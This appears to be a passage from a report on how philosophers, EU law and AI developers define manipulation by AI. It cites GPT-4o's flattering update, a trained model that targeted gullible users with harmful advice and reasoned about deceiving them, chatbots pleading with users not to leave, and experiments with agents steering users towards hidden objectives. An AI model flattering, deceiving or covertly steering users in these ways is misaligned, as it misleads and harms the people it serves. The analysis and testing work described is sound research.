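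OpenAI's conduct partly fits this description. People are usually called reckless when they ignore a risk they know about, and the company released the update despite its own discussions of sycophancy and the doubts of some testers. But its tests had given reassuring results, and it acted within days once the problem was clear. It is also unclear whether the company had the aim Baron describes. If it wanted approval for its own sake, flattery was a means of getting users to do what it wanted, but it may instead have been using approval as a poor measure of how useful the answers were.

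Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty. In Manne's telling, the gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to induce that guilt, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

Joan seems manipulative if the guilt helps to explain the gifts, though someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that she is. Suppose that her relatives felt no guilt and visited no more often, and that Joan soon stopped giving presents and started complaining about her health. An observer could reasonably conclude that the gifts had been a way of getting attention, whatever Joan sincerely said about them. According to the encyclopedia, young children can also seem manipulative before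 they are capable of complicated intentions. A child who has learned that crying brings sweets may cry for that reason without any theory about how it affects her parents.

A chatbot trained on approval is like Joan in that its behaviour depends on how people have responded to it. Unlike Joan, who wants attention, it may not want anything.

### Five answers for machines

Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with this difference. One is to drop the requirement of intention entirely. Under that definition, GPT-4o manipulated any user who overrated a bad idea because of its praise. But a misprinted timetable also gives travellers false beliefs, and nobody would say that it manipulates them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random. A definition without intention needs another condition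 to exclude such accidents.

The opposite answer is that manipulation requires intention. On a non-moralised definition, this does not excuse OpenAI, since a company can act wrongly by carelessly releasing a harmful product. But whether manipulation occurred would then depend on facts that make no difference to users. Suppose OpenAI had noticed the flattery on Sunday and kept it because people liked it. The flattery would arguably have become intentional that day, although the conversations were the same as on Saturday. A company could also avoid the charge of manipulation by never finding out why its product was popular.

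Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. This fits how people talk, such as when they say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, but it leaves open which influences are similar enough to manipulation. We could ask whether a reply would be manipulation if a person had chosen it deliberately, but the answer depends on what we imagine that person wants and believes. Someone who says "This is a brilliant plan" is manipulating if they want a favour and think the plan is poor, but not if they honestly admire it.

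Klenk's indifference account does not need an imagined person. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) proposes that the function of the influence can replace the influencer's motive. A "watch next" suggestion on a video site, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. If revealing reasons is not also part of its function, the suggestion is manipulative, whether or not anyone intended this. The timetable is no longer a problem, because the misprint is not there to get travellers to do anything.

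This answer is plausible for GPT-4o but not simple to apply. To the extent that training favoured praise because users rewarded it, the praise had the function of winning approval. But OpenAI also rewarded correct and helpful answers, so many replies probably had the function of helping users as well. According to Yao's results, some deference comes from imitating text, and it may never have had the function of pleasing a user.

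Klenk suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. The version that OpenAI restored allows a rough comparison. If the restored version pointed out a flaw in a plan that the update praised, that would be some evidence that the update was more indifferent to reasons. Klenk also admits that his criterion might classify all generative AI as manipulative, since a program that only predicts text doesn't aim to reveal reasons to anyone. Adding a requirement that the influence be there because of its effect on people would reduce this risk.

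Finally, the encyclopedia describes the option of calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Klenk gives the example of a website owner whose software tries out several designs and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may trick or wear down customers, and the owner may never have looked at it.

This seems right about the website owner, and OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy is relevant. But another company could test thoroughly for sycophancy and, through bad luck, still release a model that behaves identically. Its users would get the same undeserved praise, and it would be odd if only OpenAI's users were manipulated. Carelessness therefore explains who is to blame better than it defines manipulation. The function of the replies is a better basis for a definition, because it is the same for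 both companies' users and still excludes accidents.

### Incentives and behaviour instead of motives

Carroll and colleagues try to make such questions measurable. They describe manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and define the first two without assuming that a system has a mind. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.

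Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. In GPT-4o's case, a reply affects how the user feels, the user's feelings affect the rating, and the rating affects the reward. The model therefore has an incentive to influence the user's feelings. It would have no such incentive if a calculator checked its sums and set the reward. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because training may never produce the behaviour that would earn the reward.

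Evidence of intent has to come from how a system behaves when circumstances change. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal, which is to ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, researchers could tell a trained chatbot that a particular user dislikes flattery and see whether it finds another way to please that user. If it kept flattering everyone, the flattery would look more like a habit left over from training.

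In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the same trained model gave different advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character. This is good evidence of targeting but weaker evidence of planning, since a simple learned rule, such as encouraging anyone who seems gullible, could produce the same result.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. The notes would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if they reflected how the model reached its replies, but other research has found that such notes can misrepresent a model's reasoning. Training may also have taught the model to produce justifications for whatever earned approval.

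### When influence changes the standard for judging it

Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with how they were before is too crude, because people change anyway, often for the better, for instance when they read the news. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how people's preferences would have developed without the system. But it is unclear what "without the system" means for a social media feed. People might instead have seen posts in chronological order, used a competitor's platform or used none. They might also have become more polarised without the feed, in which case a feed that kept them moderate would count as having shifted them.

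Another approach is to ask people what they want from the system. A platform could ask how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But the system's influence may have altered their answers. Suppose a novelist wants honest criticism from a chatbot but gets praise instead, and after a year she finds criticism unhelpful and rates the praise highly. The chatbot has served her badly by her earlier preference but well by her present one.

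Neither the earlier nor the later preference is always the right standard. Judging by the earlier one would count against a music teacher whose bored pupil comes to love opera, while judging by the later one would make successful brainwashing acceptable. If the company trains its next model on the novelist's new ratings, the training will reward praising her even more, and the ratings will contain no sign that anything has gone wrong.

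### Byrnes on guidance and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether any principle separates manipulating people from changing their goals in a good way, which he calls counsel. He wants a definition precise enough to build into a future AI that might be very good at influencing people.

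Byrnes thinks the ordinary distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will causes her actions but nothing causes her will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will and say he manipulated her. But everyone's desires have causes, including biology, upbringing and other people's advice. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict how people will respond to it, the less sense it can make of the idea that some of their choices are purely their own. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

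This is a serious problem for definitions that depend on where a choice ultimately came from, but less of a problem for the trickery account. Bob has given someone a false belief about a button, whatever causes human decisions. The cases are harder when an AI changes what someone wants without saying anything false, and there may be no agreed standard for what they ought to want.

Byrnes considers several repairs. One is to penalise an AI for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing, but he objects that even telling people plain facts can change what they want. Another is to ask whether the AI moves people towards or away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. He takes this more seriously, but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and does not know how to train an AI to aim at it.

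Byrnes is more sympathetic to the idea of an AI that gives people information without trying to affect what they end up wanting. But he thinks explaining something well requires caring about the explanation's effect. A teacher has to notice where a student is confused and try different explanations until the student understands. One reply is that a teacher can aim for understanding without aiming for agreement. This is close to Klenk's view that people who care about the process but not the outcome do not seem manipulative. Byrnes answers that beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to work reliably, since what people come to understand also changes what they want.

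The remaining option is to give up on defining manipulation and have the AI learn which interactions people consider good or bad. Byrnes notes that this may seem the obvious solution to people who work on language models, but he does not say whether it would work for those models. He worries that it might not be enough for the kind of AI he studies, because people's judgement and culture can shift gradually. An AI that had learned to respect people's standards could slowly change them, and people might still approve of its actions at each step.

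## How the EU AI Act and AI developers define manipulation

Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation that engineers could build into a future AI. Companies that sell AI in the European Union already have to work with a legal definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AI developers have also written their own definitions, partly to test their models.

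The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Parliament and member states amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows no change to this clause. The Act does not define its main terms. The Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that this interpretation does not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

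A company breaks the ban if it markets, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
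- The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

### The banned techniques

Subliminal techniques work "beyond a person's consciousness". Clear examples are an image shown too briefly to notice and a spoken message masked by other sounds. These fit the strict idea of bypassing reason, because they give people nothing to think about. But the European Commission also counts influence when people are unaware of how it works or how it affects them, and it lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. This wider definition is close to the hidden influence account. A medical chatbot that chose its figures as Dr Rasmussin does might therefore be using a subliminal technique.

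The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those meant to influence behaviour in ways that undermine autonomy and free choice. It says they typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or features of the situation. This description combines the idea of subverting reason with Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness. It also ties manipulation to autonomy, though Sarah Buss denies that the two have much to do with each other.

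The Act's ban can also cover open pressure. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The ban is therefore wider than the hidden influence account, though "cannot resist" is a demanding standard. The father who bought his son a phone to stop the nagging could have refused, so the nagging would not meet it. Read literally, the recital covers open pressure only when it is roughly strong enough for some theorists to call it coercion.

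Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people, so a system can use them even if nobody intends to cause a false belief. The European Commission also cites consumer case law holding that accurate information can mislead people through the way it is presented, so the ban could cover a chatbot that misleads people with carefully selected truths. The ban may not cover a chatbot that makes things up by accident, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

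### Purpose without a human intention

According to the European Commission, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intends the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training on human feedback rewards them. The objective can belong to the provider, the organisation using the system or the system itself, and an effect is enough even without an objective.

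In one of the European Commission's examples, a provider builds a chatbot to encourage healthy living. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies, whatever the provider intended, if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

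This resembles Klenk's proposal to replace the influencer's motive with the function of the influence. But the European Commission does not count a system as using a purposefully manipulative technique if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Whether the same flattery counts can therefore depend on how careful the provider was. This makes more sense in a law that fines companies than in a definition of manipulation, because fines can only influence what a company controls, such as how careful it is.

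OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update two months after the ban began to apply. Users' approval had probably helped produce the flattery, so the flattery was arguably more than incidental. A case against the company would probably have depended on its precautions and on whether serious harm was likely.

### When a technique impairs a decision

According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting them. Lies clearly impair such a decision. If a chatbot had invented the layoffs that made Nadia turn down a job, it would have deprived her of information she needed.

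Nagging fits the Act's wording less well, because the father who gives in knows everything relevant about the phone and his son's behaviour. His decision is therefore informed, even though he thinks it is wrong. The European Commission partly addresses this by referring to "informed and autonomous decisions", since "autonomous" could include acting on one's own judgement. The Act itself uses only "informed", so a court might read it more narrowly.

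The technique must also change what the person decides. Suppose a chatbot terrifies a man into accepting an operation he would have accepted anyway. On Renzo's definition this can be manipulation, because the man acts for the wrong reason, but the ban does not cover it.

When national authorities decide whose judgement to consider, the European Commission tells them to start with an average member of the affected group. This follows consumer law, where the average person is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. Authorities may look at particular individuals where an average would be unhelpful, for example because a system tailors its messages. Looking at individuals matters for models like the one that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful desires only in the few users who rewarded it and would have given an average user good advice.

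### What the harm condition excludes

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall short. The guidelines give several examples of systems that are unlikely to cause enough harm:

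- A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, at the cost of some temporary stress.
- A companion app imitates human emotion to keep users engaged, without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependency.
- A security course sends trainees fake phishing messages that exploit their biases without their knowledge.

The European Commission accepts that the security course may use purposefully manipulative techniques. It therefore treats whether a technique is manipulative and whether it causes harm as separate questions, as a non-moralised definition would. An official can establish that the messages exploit a bias before asking whether they harm anyone.

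Elsewhere the European Commission is less consistent. When it distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion", it writes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, and it treats compliance with other laws as a sign of persuasion. It also says that a system which teaches a language by subliminal techniques is "not manipulative" if users know about this and freely agree. With a non-moralised definition, the Commission could instead say that the technique is manipulative but that consent makes it acceptable. This would also fit the smoking example better, where the chatbot's subliminal techniques still count as manipulation and it escapes the ban because it does little harm.

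The harm condition probably excludes most of the chatbot replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied. The chatbots' pleas not to leave may be trickery and pressure, but they prolonged conversations only briefly. Repeated over months, such pleas could contribute to dependency and serious psychological harm, which the ban covers. The European Commission concluded in its 2026 report that the existing bans cover the most harmful dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices they may not want) and addictive designs. It also promised to monitor AI companions closely.

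Much political manipulation may also fall outside the Act's ban. A chatbot that changes someone's vote by lying impairs their ability to make an informed decision, but the voter may suffer no injury, illness or financial loss. The European Commission mentions broader social harms mainly as something that can add to these other kinds of harm.

A system that falls outside this ban may still be illegal. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive business practices even if they cause no significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits dark patterns on online platforms. A subscription that is tedious to cancel may therefore break another law, even if it costs each customer only a few euros.

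### Developers' definitions

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind chose a much wider definition. Klenk reports that they counted an influence as manipulation if it bypassed rationality, tricked people or put pressure on them. They argued that covering more kinds of influence would make AI safer, but admitted that their definition might be "too wide-ranging".

Klenk objects that a definition made of a list has the faults of every item on the list. If "bypassing rationality" includes ordinary trust in what other people say, so does the whole definition. The items also need different remedies, since a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but does little about pressure. How serious these objections are depends on what the definition is used for. A company choosing which conversations to review can tolerate some false alarms. The same definition would work badly as a rule for every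 reply, because it might stop a chatbot from mentioning a frightening but relevant fact.

Google DeepMind now uses a narrower definition for a different purpose in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. In September 2025, the company added a "critical capability level", a threshold of concern, for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

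This definition explains when manipulation is dangerous but not what makes influence manipulative. Without the word "manipulative", it would cover any model that people could misuse to change many minds, even with accurate arguments. The company therefore needs to define separately which methods count as manipulative. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, adds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides what "manipulative" means.

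The definition also concerns misuse, but a chatbot may flatter people because flattery earned approval in training, without anyone misusing it, and the conversation may be about something as ordinary as a business plan. Article 5 can apply to such a system if serious harm is likely. OpenAI's published rules for its models address the behaviour more directly by discouraging sycophancy.

### From a definition to a test

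To test for manipulation, researchers have to turn a definition into something they can measure. Sabour and colleagues tested whether AI agents steered people towards harmful choices in financial and emotional decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with hidden objectives could do so in this experiment even without being told which tactics to use.

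Like any test based on harm, this one would miss manipulation that leaves people better off. The focus on hidden objectives would also leave out an agent that openly nagged people into a bad investment.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

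Under the study's definition, an influence seems to stop being manipulation once the user understands its objective. The remaining 22 per cent of the effect would then not count as manipulation, even if false claims caused it, although it still would under the trickery account.

It is also unclear why the labels worked. People who saw them rated the advice as more biased and the model as less reliable. They may have learned to resist particular tactics, or they may have stopped trusting an adviser that came with warnings. Researchers could learn more by putting similar warnings on an honest adviser's replies. If people then ignored good advice too, the labels would be protecting them partly by making them suspicious of good and bad advice alike.

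The definition also affected how Smith and colleagues built the experiment. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants often recognised the manipulation without help and had little reason to read the labels, so the researchers made the model's manipulation subtler. This was sensible for testing whether disclosure helps, but the main experiment provides little evidence about pressure that people notice and give in to anyway.

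In its March 2026 test, Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes a model's efficacy, or how well it changes what people think and do, from its propensity, or how readily it uses manipulative tactics. Researchers first record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a baseline without AI, an AI with explicit steering or an AI with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, observe behaviour, ask participants about the experience and explain the study to them.

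Suppose one model constantly uses guilt trips but changes few minds, and another changes many minds with accurate evidence. A test of efficacy alone would make the second model look more dangerous. Measuring propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, corrects this, but it requires a list of those tactics and misses any tactic not on it.

Even the two measures together may not show that manipulation caused the change. If a model uses both guilt and good evidence, participants may be responding only to the evidence. Researchers would need to compare that model with a version that makes the same argument without the guilt. A single session would also miss slow changes, such as the novelist coming to prefer praise to criticism.

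### One message about a meal

Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." To apply the rules to this example, suppose that Amira has ordered a pizza, although her doctor has advised her to eat less salt. The company's software tested many messages and kept this one because people who received it ordered fewer takeaways and renewed their subscriptions more often. Amira feels bad and cooks at home for a week.

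| Rule or definition | Verdict on the message | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Perhaps a manipulative technique, but not a banned one | Serious harm becomes likely |
| Kenton and colleagues' definition | Manipulation, because it applies pressure | Amira doesn't mind what the assistant writes |
| Google DeepMind's capability level | Below the level of concern | Someone could use the model to shame many people into refusing vital medicine |
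| Smith and colleagues' definition | Manipulation, if the company hides its interest in renewals | The company explains this interest clearly |
| Trickery account | Manipulation, if the message aims at more shame than a pizza deserves | The meal broke a serious promise |
| Indifference account | Manipulation, because the software kept whatever worked | The company chose the message to help Amira understand her reasons |

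Amira reads the message, so it is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. But she does not know why the software chose it, so she may be unaware of how it influences her. The message contains no false statement about the meal. The best argument that it uses a technique banned by Article 5 is that it exploits her tendency to feel ashamed.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Amira knows what she ate and what her doctor said, and one unkind sentence probably doesn't appreciably impair her ability to decide about dinner. Feeling mildly ashamed and cooking at home for a week is also not significant harm.

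Now suppose that Amira has an eating disorder, which the company could infer from her purchases, and that the assistant sends similar messages after every meal. She stops eating properly and becomes ill. Her case then resembles that of the chatbot that encouraged dangerous exercise, and the ban may well apply. If her disorder counts as a disability, Article 5(1)(b) may apply too. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, and does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

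A clinic might also treat a patient with harsh messages that the patient has explicitly agreed to. The European Commission's recital does not restrict lawful medical treatment of this kind. Ordinary users may want something similar, and Klenk leaves open whether people can legitimately choose assistants that use effective but manipulative tactics.

### How the definition changes the product

Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each draws attention to some problems and leaves others unnoticed. Designers who adopt different definitions will therefore build different products. Designers of Amira's assistant who adopt the hidden influence account might add a note that the message aims to change what she eats. She would know more but might feel just as ashamed. Those who adopt the pressure account might remove the shaming language, while those who adopt the trickery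 account might check whether shame suits the facts.

The indifference account requires the company to change how the software selects messages. The company could reward messages that help users understand their options, rather than whatever reduces takeaway orders. The assistant might then tell the user how much salt the pizza contained and suggest a similar meal with less.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds to designing around hidden influence. If manipulation ends once people notice it, companies can tell users to get better at noticing it instead of changing their own behaviour. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested does help users, but still leaves them to resist a model that someone else has built to mislead them.

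Klenk doubts that a company could avoid the choice by training a filter to recognise manipulative text, because the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and innocent in another. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Asking people to label examples is also problematic, because people often fail to spot manipulation and disagree with philosophers about what it is.

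The company can look up what its software rewarded and which alternatives it rejected, information that a text filter lacks. A regulator could ask for the same records. Access to these records makes the indifference account more practical than it first seems, although someone still has to decide what counts as helping users understand their reasons.

### An approximate definition for the worst cases

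Article 5 is fairly close to the approximate definition that Sunstein thinks is enough for a legal right against manipulation. It does not define "manipulative" and limits the ban to cases of serious harm. The European Commission adds examples and recommends a narrow reading because the fines are high.

Under this approach, officials don't have to settle every philosophical dispute. If Amira suffers no significant harm, they can close her case without deciding whether a shaming message is manipulation. But companies get little certainty about borderline cases, and so far they have few decisions to guide them. When the European Commission consulted member states about the list of banned practices, most saw no need to change it, and they pointed out that nobody yet had much experience applying it.

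An approximate definition is also less helpful when the harm is serious. Suppose a chatbot gives a man an honest, well-argued case for a risky investment and clearly explains the risks. He invests his savings, which he would not otherwise have done, and suffers significant harm when he loses them. The chatbot's provider escapes the ban only because honest argument is not a manipulative technique and does not impair an informed decision. If the chatbot had instead played on his fear of missing out, an authority would have to decide whether that was manipulation or just vivid persuasion, and it could not settle this by looking at the size of his loss.
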